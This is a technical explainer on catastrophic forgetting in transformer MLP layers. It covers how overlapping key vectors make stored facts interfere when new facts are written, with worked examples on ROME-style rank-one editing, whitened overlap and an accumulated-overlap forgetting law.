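# Catastrophic Forgetting in Transformer MLP Layers: How Stored Facts with Overlapping Keys Interfere

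## How does an MLP layer store a fact?

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a neural network loses what it has already learned as it is trained on something new. A language model may then give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models the locations of thousands of invented towns, such as Bergadena, a splice of Bergamo and Pasadena, which the training data placed in Greece. The model learned where Bergadena was and then began to misplace real cities such as Milan, although none of the training questions were about Milan. Kaplan and colleagues call this loss factual forgetting.

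One explanation is that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, keeps its facts in a shared memory and finds each one by a vector, a list of numbers that represents the subject. If Bergadena and Milan have similar vectors, training the network on a fact about Bergadena will also change what it retrieves for Milan. Most research on this memory focuses on the transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers or FFNs.

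### Forgetting before transformers

The problem is much older than language models. The review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) credits its discovery to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and to Ratcliff's *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (1990). McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, and then on the matching sums that add two. Within one to five learning trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of the old sums right. Ratcliff found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in models of recognition memory.

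In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", say) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, a design psychologists write as A-B followed by A-C. The volunteers forgot the old pairs gradually and, as Hewson, Sloman and Dubova (2024) recount in *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules*, kept most of them. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost nearly all of the old pairs on a version of the same task. Psychologists call this loss "catastrophic" to distinguish it from the interference between old and new that is normal in any memory.

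The early results slightly overstate how much the networks forgot. Both founding studies used a strict test, which counted an old pattern as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its original target. They also used tiny networks. When Hewson and colleagues repeated the A-B, A-C procedure with networks of different sizes, those with 10 or 100 times the capacity they needed kept more of the old material than those with just enough.

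The explanation of forgetting from that period has held up better than the numerical results. McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff blamed the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalise. French argued more specifically that forgetting resulted largely from overlap between the network's internal representations of old and new items. Bergadena and Milan's current account derives from that idea.

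### Inside the layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a hidden state, a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and revises it layer by layer. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state, and the MLP layer then adds a vector that it computes from this token's hidden state alone. To predict the next token, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of that token's output vector (its unembedding vector) with the last token's final hidden state. The token with the highest score is the model's best guess.

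Training adjusts the weights, the numbers in the model's matrices, so that the right next token scores higher. Fine-tuning is a later round of training on a narrower set of examples, and it is usually much shorter than the general training before it.

The MLP layer itself is short enough to write out, if one leaves aside constant terms and the rescaling of its input:

FFN(x) = W_proj σ(W_fc x)

Here x is the hidden state. The matrix W_fc, the up-projection, turns it into a longer vector, typically four times as long. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each number separately; a common choice, ReLU, sets the negative ones to zero. W_proj, the down-projection, brings the vector back to its original length. Feed-forward layers like this one contain two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues,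 2020).

Many newer models use a gated version, which Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) write as B((Ax) ⊙ σ(Gx)) in *MLPs are Hebbians*. The layer multiplies Ax and σ(Gx) entry by entry (⊙), then applies the final matrix B. The output is therefore still one matrix times a vector k, where k is now (Ax) ⊙ σ(Gx).

### A matrix as a memory

A matrix times a vector is enough to make a memory. Kohonen (1972) showed how in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, and Anderson (1972) reached the same design from neuroscience in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*. Suppose there are n facts, each with a key vector k and a value vector v. The outer product v kᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. To store all the facts, add up their outer products:

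W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

To look up fact i, multiply W by its key:

W kᵢ = (kᵢ·kᵢ) vᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (kⱼ·kᵢ) vⱼ

The first term is the stored value, scaled by the squared length of its key. The second contains every other stored value, each scaled by the inner product of its key with the key in use. If all the keys are orthogonal (at right angles), those inner products are zero and recall is perfect. Otherwise the other values leak into the result. Kohonen called this leakage crosstalk and noted that it can have the same sign as the stored data or the opposite sign.

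In a made-up example, every key has length one, and the values for Italy and Greece are orthogonal vectors of length one. The memory holds Milan → Italy and one Greek town whose key has an inner product of 0.6 with Milan's. Looking up Milan returns 1.0 × Italy + 0.6 × Greece. The model picks the country with the highest score, so it still answers Italy. Adding a second Greek town whose key has the same inner product with Milan's changes the result to 1.0 × Italy + 1.2 × Greece. The model now answers Greece, an error that neither town would cause alone.

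Whether the layer recalls a fact correctly depends on the margin, which is the right answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer. In the Greek town example, the margin was 0.4 with one town and −0.2 with two. Garcia and colleagues split the margin into a signal term, which comes from the fact's own key and value, and a cross-talk term, which sums over all the other facts. They count a set of facts as stored only if every margin is positive.

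Anderson was modeling the brain, where connections between two groups of neurons change in proportion to the product of the activity at either end. Presenting a stored pattern to the first group produces its partner in the second, plus noise from the other pairs stored in the matrix. He could calculate the noise because he assumed that different patterns were uncorrelated, an assumption that fits Milan and Bergadena poorly.

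*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) models a real network's W_proj as the matrix that minimizes the total squared error between each Wkᵢ and its value vᵢ, not as one filled by simple addition. When no key is a weighted sum of the others, that matrix recalls every value exactly, even if the keys overlap heavily. So overlap need not damage facts that a network learns together. The interference arises later, when training writes a new fact and the new data includes nothing to correct errors in the old ones.

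Two algebraic results connect this kind of memory to layers that come out of ordinary training. Garcia and colleagues prove that any MLP can be rewritten as a sum over stored examples. Let φ(x) be the inner activation for input x, and let Σ̂ be the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over F examples. Then, provided Σ̂ has an inverse,

MLP(z) = (1/F) Σᵢ MLP(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ φ(z)

The identity holds because each MLP(xᵢ) is the final matrix times φ(xᵢ), so the sum produces a factor Σ̂ that cancels Σ̂⁻¹. Each example acts as a key-value pair, and the inverse matrix adjusts for the overlap among the keys. But the identity holds for any large enough and varied enough set of examples, whether or not the network learned facts from them, so we can't use it to tell what the layer remembers.

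The other result concerns training. The review *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) explains that a linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard method, ends up with its starting weights plus a sum of outer products. Each training step adds the outer product of an input and an error signal, so the inputs serve as keys and the error signals as values. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) stresses that this holds for any linear layer trained by gradient descent. That includes the matrices inside attention, so we need experiments, not just this algebra, to justify looking for facts in the MLP layers in particular.

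### Evidence from trained models

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* traces the idea of treating the feed-forward block as a memory to the researchers who introduced the transformer. Geva and colleagues examined what such a memory held, treating each inner unit as a separate memory cell. The unit's row in the first matrix is a key, which detects some pattern in the input, and its vector in the second matrix is a value, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to how strongly the key responds.

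The researchers studied a 16-layer language model with 4,096 such cells per layer. They chose 160 keys at random, found the 25 stretches of training text that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly shallow. One key, for example, responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, the patterns had more to do with meaning, and one key responded to text about television shows.

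The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues compared the token that each value vector promoted most with the token that came next in the text that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. Starting at layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5%. That is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%, but it leaves most cells unexplained.

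A single cell usually did not determine the layer's output either. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the cells in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its cells. A pattern such as "ends with a time range" is also not a fact about a subject. The study made it plausible that MLP layers act as memories, but it did not locate where a model stores a fact such as "Milan is in Italy".

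Meng and colleagues studied facts directly with a method they called causal tracing. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they record every internal state. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model tends to stop predicting the answer, "Seattle". The third run repeats the noisy one but restores a single internal state from the first. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carries information the answer depends on.

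Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the hidden state at layer 15 for the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the contribution of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network receive a representation of the subject and output stored information about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

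This kind of tracing shows which states the answer passes through, but not whether the weights there store the fact. To investigate this, they rewrote individual facts in the W_proj of a single layer.

Both studies used models that are small and old by current standards, and later work has found that the location varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on newer models. Early MLP layers again mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention layers had the larger effect in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

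Choe and colleagues' evidence is mixed. When they cut those attention layers out of the restored path, the effect barely shrank, which is surprising if the layers caused it. A cruder test, which set the output of five neighbouring layers to zero, again favoured attention. They attribute the discrepancy to the cutting method. That may be right, but the case for attention is still weaker than the case for MLP layers in GPT-2.

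Fine-tuning results, however, point to the MLP layers. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters, one of the models in which tracing had shown a larger role for attention. The model got 1% of the new facts right when they trained only the attention weights, and 94% when they trained only the MLP layers. Fine-tuning may not write new facts in quite the same place the model reads old ones from.

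Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a one-layer transformer can store a whole set of facts in either its attention matrices or its MLP, as long as the one it uses is large enough. MLP layers probably hold much of a model's factual knowledge and attention weights some of it, in proportions that vary between model families.

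### What counts as a key

Papers on this topic use the word "key" for different vectors. Geva and colleagues use it for a row of the first weight matrix, which is fixed across inputs. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it for the activations that the layer computes from its input. The literature on model editing, which means changing a chosen fact by computing an update to the weights, also uses it this way. Meng and colleagues take the key from just after the nonlinearity, at the last token of the fact's subject, and average it over 50 short random openings so that it does not depend on one context. The "keys" in attention are unrelated.

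In the fine-tuning work of Kaplan and colleagues, the key is the subject's internal representation. They track how it changes during training by reading the layer 14 hidden state at the last token of the subject's name. Their matrix W represents the whole network's mapping from subject to answer, rather than W_proj, and its values are the unembedding vectors of the answers. Their account therefore depends less on where facts are stored, because it requires only that new facts enter the same store as old ones.

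In theoretical work, a key is just a vector that the researchers specify. Nichani and colleagues mostly draw their keys at random from a sphere, while Garcia and colleagues also allow clustered keys.

Overlap between two hidden states can differ from overlap between their inner activations, because W_fc and the nonlinearity transform one into the other. For example, two inputs that point in opposite directions have a cosine similarity of −1. With ReLU in the formula above, every inner unit that is active for one input is inactive for the other, so their inner activations have an overlap of exactly zero. A similarity of 0.7 between two cities' hidden states is therefore not directly comparable to a 0.7 from an editing paper.

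## What does writing one fact do to the others?

Take a matrix W that already returns Italy for Milan, and suppose that training now has to add Bergadena → Greece. Let k be Bergadena's key and v the value it should return. Before training, W returns Wk for this key, so it is off by the error

e = v − Wk

The simplest loss for such a memory is half the squared length of e. Gradient descent changes every entry of W in proportion to how fast that change lowers the loss. Raising the entry in row a and column b by a small amount raises the a-th output by that amount times the b-th number of k, so the loss falls at the rate eₐk_b. Together these rates form the outer product e kᵀ, and one training step adds

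ΔW = η e kᵀ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is a rank-one update: one output vector times one key vector.

Now look up Milan, whose key is k_M. The step has changed its output by

ΔW k_M = η (k·k_M) e

Correcting the output for Bergadena also moves the output for Milan in the same direction, by an amount proportional to the overlap between their keys. This shift doesn't depend on the value stored for Milan.

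Bergadena's output moves by η (k·k) e, so Milan's output moves (k·k_M)/(k·k) times as far. When both keys have length one, that fraction is the key overlap. The learning rate η cancels out of the fraction, so halving it roughly doubles the number of steps needed to write the Bergadena fact but leaves Milan's final output the same.

If training continues on Bergadena alone, each step shrinks the error without turning it, and the steps add up to

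ΔW = e kᵀ / (k·k)

This is the smallest change to W that moves the output for k by e, where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying a vector by a matrix of size s makes it at most s times as long, so any change that moves the output for k by e must have a size of at least |e|/|k|, and this one has exactly that size. Keeping the weight change small therefore does not protect the fact about Milan, because even the smallest change that writes the new fact also alters the output for Milan.

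Training on the Milan fact again could repair the interference, but fine-tuning only on new facts never revisits it. The review *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) recommends this same step, which it calls Widrow-Hoff learning, for storing facts whose keys overlap.

### A worked example

Let the outputs be two scores, for Italy and Greece in that order. The memory is

W = [[2, 0], [0, 0]]

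Milan's key is (1, 0), so its scores are (2, 0) and the model answers Italy with a margin of 2. Bergadena's key is (0.8, 0.6), which also has length one and overlaps Milan's by 0.8. The memory gives Bergadena scores of (1.6, 0), so the model answers Italy for this unknown town too. The target scores are (0, 2), so the error is (−1.6, 2).

The exact write adds this error times Bergadena's key. Bergadena now scores (0, 2), as intended. Milan's scores also shift by 0.8 of the error, or (−1.28, 1.6), from (2, 0) to (0.72, 1.6), so the model now places Milan in Greece.

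Suppose instead that Bergadena's key overlaps Milan's by only 0.1. Bergadena's scores start at (0.2, 0), the error is (−0.2, 2), and Milan ends at (1.98, 0.2), which is still Italian by a wide margin. For a general overlap r, Milan ends at (2 − 2r², 2r). The two scores are equal when r² + r = 1, or r ≈ 0.618. As r rises toward that value, the margin for the correct answer shrinks, and beyond it the model gives the wrong answer. A test that checks only answers would therefore show no damage at r = 0.6 and a lost fact at r = 0.63.

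The memory can store both facts. The matrix [[2, −2.67], [0, 3.33]] returns (2, 0) for Milan and (0, 2) for Bergadena, up to rounding. Training on Bergadena alone does not reach this matrix, because the loss has no term for Milan and another matrix that fits Bergadena is closer to the starting weights.

### The same step with probabilities

Language models train on cross-entropy rather than squared error. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Kaplan and colleagues work out the step for this loss. Their memory W returns the vector Wk for a subject with key k, and the score of answer y is u_y·Wk, where u_y is the answer's unembedding vector.

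The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of y is the probability p_y, minus one if y is the right answer. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is the sum over answers of that derivative times u_y kᵀ. For a new fact with answer a, one step therefore adds

ΔW = η (u_a − ū) kᵀ

where ū is the average unembedding vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The error is now the gap between the right answer's vector and the vector the model expected. For a stored subject whose key has overlap ρ with the new one, the score of answer y changes by

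η (u_y · (u_a − ū)) ρ

According to Kaplan and colleagues, the answers determine how strong the push is, and the key overlap determines which stored facts receive it. The push can also help a stored fact, as when writing that a new town is in Italy raises Italy's score for Milan because the town's key is close to Milan's.

In the worked example, let the unembedding vectors for Italy and Greece be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let η be 1. Bergadena's initial scores of (1.6, 0) give Italy a probability of 0.83. The first step moves Bergadena to (0.77, 0.83), so the model now correctly places it in Greece. Milan moves to (1.33, 0.67), so the model still places it in Italy. But Greece has a probability of only 0.52 for Bergadena, so the loss is still far from zero and training continues. The second step moves Bergadena to (0.28, 1.32) and Milan to (0.95, 1.05), so the model now wrongly places Milan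 in Greece. The model had already learned the new fact after the first step, and the second improved only its confidence about Bergadena.

The push shrinks as the new answer's probability approaches one, because ū then approaches u_a. Writing a fact that the model already predicts with near certainty therefore hardly changes the weights.

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) had already proved a version of this result for inputs that represent single tokens, and *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) relies on the same rank-one form for every weight matrix in an MLP layer.

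Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, give the most general form of the interference formula. In their model, a first matrix turns the key into a hidden state, a normalization step rescales that state, and a second matrix reads out the answer. They train both matrices on n new facts. If h is the hidden state of an old fact with key k_old, then at every moment

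rate of change of h = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b·k_old) δ_b

where δ_b is the gradient of new fact b's loss with respect to its own hidden state. This is exact in the limit of very small steps, provided the keys stay fixed. The second matrix and the normalization affect the errors δ_b but not the overlaps that weight them. They do affect what happens afterwards, because two facts whose hidden states move by the same vector need not see the same change in their scores.

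Fine-tuning in practice produces a more complicated update than a single outer product. In *Behemoth* (2026), when a model was fully fine-tuned on a dataset with one edited fact, fewer than 40 of the 256 possible directions accounted for 95% of the change in the weight matrices. A rank above one is expected, because the dataset also contained unedited examples, each with its own keys. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, also adds to the rank because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately.

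### Writing a fact while sparing the others

Gradient descent on Bergadena uses no information about the keys of other facts. An editor who has some information about those keys can choose a better write. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues used to rewrite single facts in W_proj, is based on this idea.

Collect the stored keys as the columns of a matrix K and their values as the columns of V. Because Meng and colleagues treat the current W as the least-squares fit to these pairs, the derivative of its total squared error is zero, which gives

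W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

They then look for a new matrix Ŵ that makes the same total error as small as possible while satisfying Ŵk = v exactly for the new pair. The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier: subtract Λᵀ(Ŵk − v) from half the squared error, where Λ is a vector still to find, and set the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero. The result is

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W, and writing C for K Kᵀ, leaves

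(Ŵ − W) C = Λ kᵀ

and, because C is symmetric,

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk = v then fixes the multiplier:

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The update still has rank one, and Λ still points along the error. The only change is that C⁻¹k replaces k. The matrix C is large along directions that many stored keys share, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the written key along those directions and reduces the write's effect on the facts stored there.

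Because nobody has a list of the keys in a trained model, Meng and colleagues estimate C by running Wikipedia text through the model and collecting the vectors that reach W_proj. They find v by a separate optimization, searching for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer without much changing its predictions after "[subject] is a".

The update formula does not require W to be a least-squares optimum, an assumption that looks doubtful because nobody trains W_proj that way. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) derives the same update by minimizing the expected squared change in the output for a randomly chosen old key, subject to the new fact being stored correctly. This derivation holds however the old weights were learned. It does require C to describe the keys of the facts worth protecting, which a sample of Wikipedia tokens only approximates.

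### The whitened overlap p

Multiplying the ROME update by the key k_j of a stored fact gives its interference:

(Ŵ − W) k_j = p(k, k_j) (v − Wk)

p(k, k_j) = (C⁻¹k)ᵀk_j / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced this coefficient, p. It replaces plain overlap, so writing a new fact moves the stored fact by p times the new fact's error.

p compares the two keys after whitening, which multiplies each key by C^(−1/2), one of two equal factors of C⁻¹. Whitening rescales the space so that the stored keys as a group have the same spread in every direction. The numerator of p is the inner product of the two whitened keys, and the denominator is the squared length of the written key after whitening. If C is the identity matrix, p reduces to the plain overlap divided by k·k. When p is zero, the edit does not change the stored fact.

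In the worked example, let C = diag(9, 1), as if nine stored keys lay along Milan's direction for every one along (0, 1). Then C⁻¹k is (0.089, 0.6), its inner product with k is 0.431, and p for Milan is 0.089/0.431 = 0.206. The same write that changed the answer for Milan to Greece now leaves Milan's output at (1.67, 0.41), so the model keeps its original answer.

This increases the interference with the rarely used key (0, 1), whose coefficient rises from 0.6 under the plain write to 1.39 under the whitened one. The memory returned (0, 0) for that key before the whitened write and returns (−2.23, 2.78) after it, a higher score for Greece than it gives for Bergadena. The table compares the two writes with a third that leaves Milan unchanged, which is the idea behind editing methods that use null-space projection. The last column is the sum of the squared coefficients over the ten stored keys.

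| Write | Coefficient for Milan | Milan's scores (Italy, Greece) | Coefficient for (0, 1) | Sum of squares over ten keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (C = identity) | 0.8 | (0.72, 1.6) | 0.6 | 6.12 |
| Whitened (C = diag(9, 1)) | 0.206 | (1.67, 0.41) | 1.39 | 2.32 |
| No effect on Milan | 0 | (2, 0) | 1.67 | 2.78 |

The whitened write does the least total damage, as its derivation guarantees. It shifts damage to less-used directions, which reduces the average damage but increases it for facts whose keys lie in those directions.

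The value of p depends on which of the two facts is written. Writing Bergadena moves Milan by 0.206 of the error, but writing a new fact about Milan would move Bergadena by 0.8 of it. p can also exceed 1, which means that a stored fact moves further than the fact being edited. Hu and colleagues, however, describe values near 1 as a sign that two facts are nearly identical.

Liu and colleagues measured a related problem in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after writing several facts about one subject at once. The subject's key in a plain statement was very similar to its key in a question or an instruction, with cosines of 0.88 to 0.92, yet the edit's effect on the layer's output differed by 26.1 units between phrasings. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced that difference to 17.4. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same replacement reduced it from 2.6 to 2.2. These measurements cover rephrasings of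 the edited subject, not other subjects, so they show the amplification but not that it destroys unrelated facts.

*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) suggests that the same amplification may be one reason why a method that whitens with a running estimate of C does worse early in a long series of edits. At that stage, the estimate has far more spread in some directions than in others.

MEMIT, a successor to ROME that writes many facts in one batch, allows some error on the new facts. *DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai et al., 2025) presents the method as minimizing the squared error on the new facts plus the squared change on old keys. For a single fact, the key side of the update becomes (C + kkᵀ)⁻¹k, which equals C⁻¹k divided by 1 + kᵀC⁻¹k. It therefore points the same way as ROME's, and the ratio of Milan's movement to Bergadena's is still p. Both move less, so in this form MEMIT spares old facts only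 by learning less of the new one. With the numbers above, Bergadena would get only 30% of its correction and stay in Italy, at (1.12, 0.60).

### Many writes

Hu and colleagues extend the formula to a long series of edits. Let eᵢ be the error that edit i corrects, measured on the weights as the previous edits left them. After n edits, the output for an original fact with key k_j has moved by

Σᵢ p(kᵢ, k_j) eᵢ, with i running from 1 to n

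For a fact written by edit j, the same sum starts at i = j + 1, because edit j set the fact's output exactly right and only later edits can disturb it. The most recent edit is therefore intact, and the earliest ones have suffered the most interference. ROME makes this worse by estimating C only once, from the original model, so the keys of edited facts are never added to the set of keys whose outputs the update is designed to preserve.

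Hu and colleagues write that interference accumulates linearly, towards infinity. This happens when the terms point the same way. When their signs and directions vary at random, they partly cancel, and the total grows like √n, where n is the number of terms. Palit and colleagues find both patterns in their model, where errors that the new facts share add up in full and fact-specific errors largely cancel. The coefficients that Hu and colleagues measured in real models scatter around zero, which by itself favours the slower √n growth.

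Cao and colleagues make the difference precise. They write each edit as αᵢβᵢᵀ, where αᵢ is the output vector it adds and βᵢ is the key-side vector that determines which inputs trigger it. A fact with key k then moves by the sum of (βᵢ·k)αᵢ, and the squared length of that movement is

Σᵢ Σⱼ (βᵢ·k)(βⱼ·k)(αᵢ·αⱼ)

Suppose 100 edits each trigger at strength 0.1 on a stored fact and have output vectors of length one. If the output vectors are all the same, the fact's output moves by 10. If they are all orthogonal, the cross terms between different edits vanish and it moves by 1. Orthogonal output vectors therefore greatly reduce the damage but cannot remove it, because each edit still adds its squared key-side overlap to the squared distance moved. Kaplan and colleagues build their forgetting law on these squared overlaps.

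### The accumulated-overlap law

Consider a fact that the model knew before fine-tuning, with margin m, and M new facts whose keys have overlaps ρ₁ to ρ_M with its key. Kaplan and colleagues treat the unembedding vectors as random directions in a space of d dimensions. The inner product of two different answers' vectors then has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/d. Writing one new fact changes the score of an unrelated answer by a random amount with a variance of roughly η²ρ²/d. Variances of uncorrelated changes add, so what matters over the whole run is

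S = ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_M²

which is M times the mean squared overlap. Kaplan and colleagues prove that the variance of the total change is at most a constant times η²S/d.

The model forgets the fact when some rival's score gains more than m on the right answer's. If the total change follows a bell curve, the chance of this depends on how many standard deviations fit into the margin:

Pr[forget] ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

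where g is a decreasing function. Forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, closer keys or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a wider margin or more dimensions.

Because S adds up squared overlaps, new facts with close keys contribute much more to it. A hundred new facts with an overlap of 0.8 give S = 64, the same as 6,400 new facts with an overlap of 0.1. With d = 1,600 and η = 1, and ignoring the constant, S = 64 gives a standard deviation of 0.2, so a margin of 0.4 is two standard deviations. Four times as many new facts with the same overlaps would double the standard deviation to 0.4, making the margin only one standard deviation.

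The short formula leaves out the direct pull of each new answer. Writing Bergadena → Greece raises Greece's score for Milan by about ηρ, less whatever probability Greece already had. This push is systematic, and it is the only effect in the two-city example. The full formula subtracts this bias from the margin. The short version omits it because it is small when there are many new facts, all with different answers. For equal overlaps, the random part of the change is about ρη√(M/d), so it matches the direct pull only once M, the number of new facts, reaches about d. For a handful of new facts, the two-city arithmetic gives a better estimate.

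### What the law assumes

The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed. This holds exactly for ROME at the layer it edits, because changing W_proj cannot alter the keys entering it. Fine-tuning breaks the assumption because it changes the layers that produce the keys. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned on invented towns with realistic names, the layer 14 hidden states of held-out subjects moved by an average cosine distance of about 0.11. Roughly 0.05 of that shift appeared within the first epoch regardless of the kind of name used, as the model learned the question format. The law does not account for these shifts, though a changed key alters what the memory returns even if the memory itself stays the same.

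It also works only to first order in the learning rate η. It adds up one step per new fact and computes each step as if the others had not happened, whereas actual training makes many passes, and later steps respond to what earlier ones did. For a fixed number of steps, a lower η moves the weights less and causes less forgetting. But if training runs until the model knows the new facts, the extra steps make up for their smaller size, as they did for Bergadena, and much of the apparent protection disappears.

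The proof also requires that every new fact have a different answer and that none share the held-out fact's answer. The experiments break both conditions, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge, because their answers are country names. Their largest run has a million invented towns but only about 200 countries, so each country is the answer for some 5,000 towns on average. The direct pulls towards Greece then add up over every Greek town instead of staying small, offset only by the probability that the model already gave to Greece.

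Kaplan and colleagues reply that repeated answers only enlarge the constant in the variance bound, and that forgetting still rises with S for any fixed pattern of repetition. This is true, but the pattern changes when the number of towns grows and the list of countries does not, so S is not the only difference between a small run and a large one. A related condition, that no single answer collects much total probability across all the new subjects, has the same problem. Each town's probabilities sum to one, so the probabilities for a million towns add up to a million, spread over only a few hundred countries.

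Treating the answer vectors as random is another simplification. If the vectors for Italy and Greece share a large component, as those of two European countries might, a push towards Greece also raises Italy's score, and the margin shrinks by less than the formula implies.

The last step is to assume a bell curve, and it is the only step that Kaplan and colleagues mark as heuristic. Sums of many small, uncorrelated terms, like theirs, often look Gaussian, but lack of correlation alone does not guarantee it. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) lends some support, since it reports Gaussian-like margins in a memory built by summing outer products of random vectors. According to the same analysis, perfect recall depends on the lowest margin, and a calculation for a typical fact cannot rule out a small set of facts with unusually low margins.

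Apart from the issue with the bell curve, the law also uses the proof's upper limit on the variance as if it were the variance itself. A higher limit does not necessarily mean more forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula only to rank conditions. They predict that new facts with more accumulated overlap will do more damage, and they test this ranking with fine-tuning runs.

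## Why do the keys of different facts overlap?

The forgetting law depends on the overlap between new keys and old ones, which has two causes. First, a model stores far more facts than its vectors have dimensions, so their keys can't all be orthogonal. Second, subjects with related meanings have similar keys. Milan and Turin, for example, have similar keys because both are Italian cities, and a larger network would not change that.

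### A lack of room

A space of d dimensions holds at most d vectors that are all at right angles to each other, but many more fit if they may overlap slightly. A fixed vector of length one and another that points in a random direction typically have an inner product of about 1/√d in size, as often negative as positive. If the first axis runs along the fixed vector, the inner product is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to one and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. For d = 1,600, the number of dimensions in a hidden state of GPT-2 XL, the typical overlap is about 0.025.

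In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. According to *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), the number of almost orthogonal vectors that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Features in superposition compete for limited capacity, and the inner products between their vectors help determine how cleanly the network can separate them.

In return, the network can store many more facts. Nichani and colleagues proved that a d-by-d matrix can store about d² facts, up to logarithmic factors, when the keys and answer vectors are random. With orthogonal keys the limit is d, because a d-dimensional space has room for only d of them. Their proof uses the plain sum of outer products. Suppose the memory holds n facts, each with a different answer. When the model looks up one subject, the right answer scores about 1. A wrong answer's score is a sum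 of about n terms, one for each stored fact. Each term is the product of two random overlaps, one between keys and one between answer vectors, so its size is about 1/d. The signs are random, so the sum has size about √n/d, which stays well below 1 as long as n is well below d².

A fact must beat the highest of its rivals, not just a typical one, which is where the logarithm comes from. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated the exact limit for the best possible matrix:

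n log n = d²/2

With d = 1,600, this allows about 110,000 facts, compared with 1,600 for orthogonal keys. The formula holds in the limit of large d, and the simulated networks stored more facts than it predicts.

In the same analysis, the best matrix outperforms the plain sum by raising each right answer's score just above the strongest rival's, whereas the plain sum's scores vary widely. A memory filled to its limit would therefore have thin margins between right and wrong answers, and by the forgetting law it would lose facts easily. The analysis does not establish how close any particular language model comes to this limit.

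Nichani and colleagues' result also requires each fact to have a different answer. When many facts share a few answers, such as when many towns are in the same country, the capacity of a single matrix may fall to about d facts.

Training can reach this extra capacity quickly. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimizer that gives roughly equal weight to every direction in which the gradient would change the matrix. The keys are random, and the i-th most common fact appears with frequency proportional to 1/iᵃ. One step of gradient descent stores about d^(1/(2a)) facts, and one step of Muon stores about d^(1 + 1/(2a)). For a = 1.5 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, gradient descent stores 10 facts in one step and Muon stores 10,000, which exceeds the orthogonal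 limit of 1,000. In a simplified version of longer training, both methods eventually approach d² facts.

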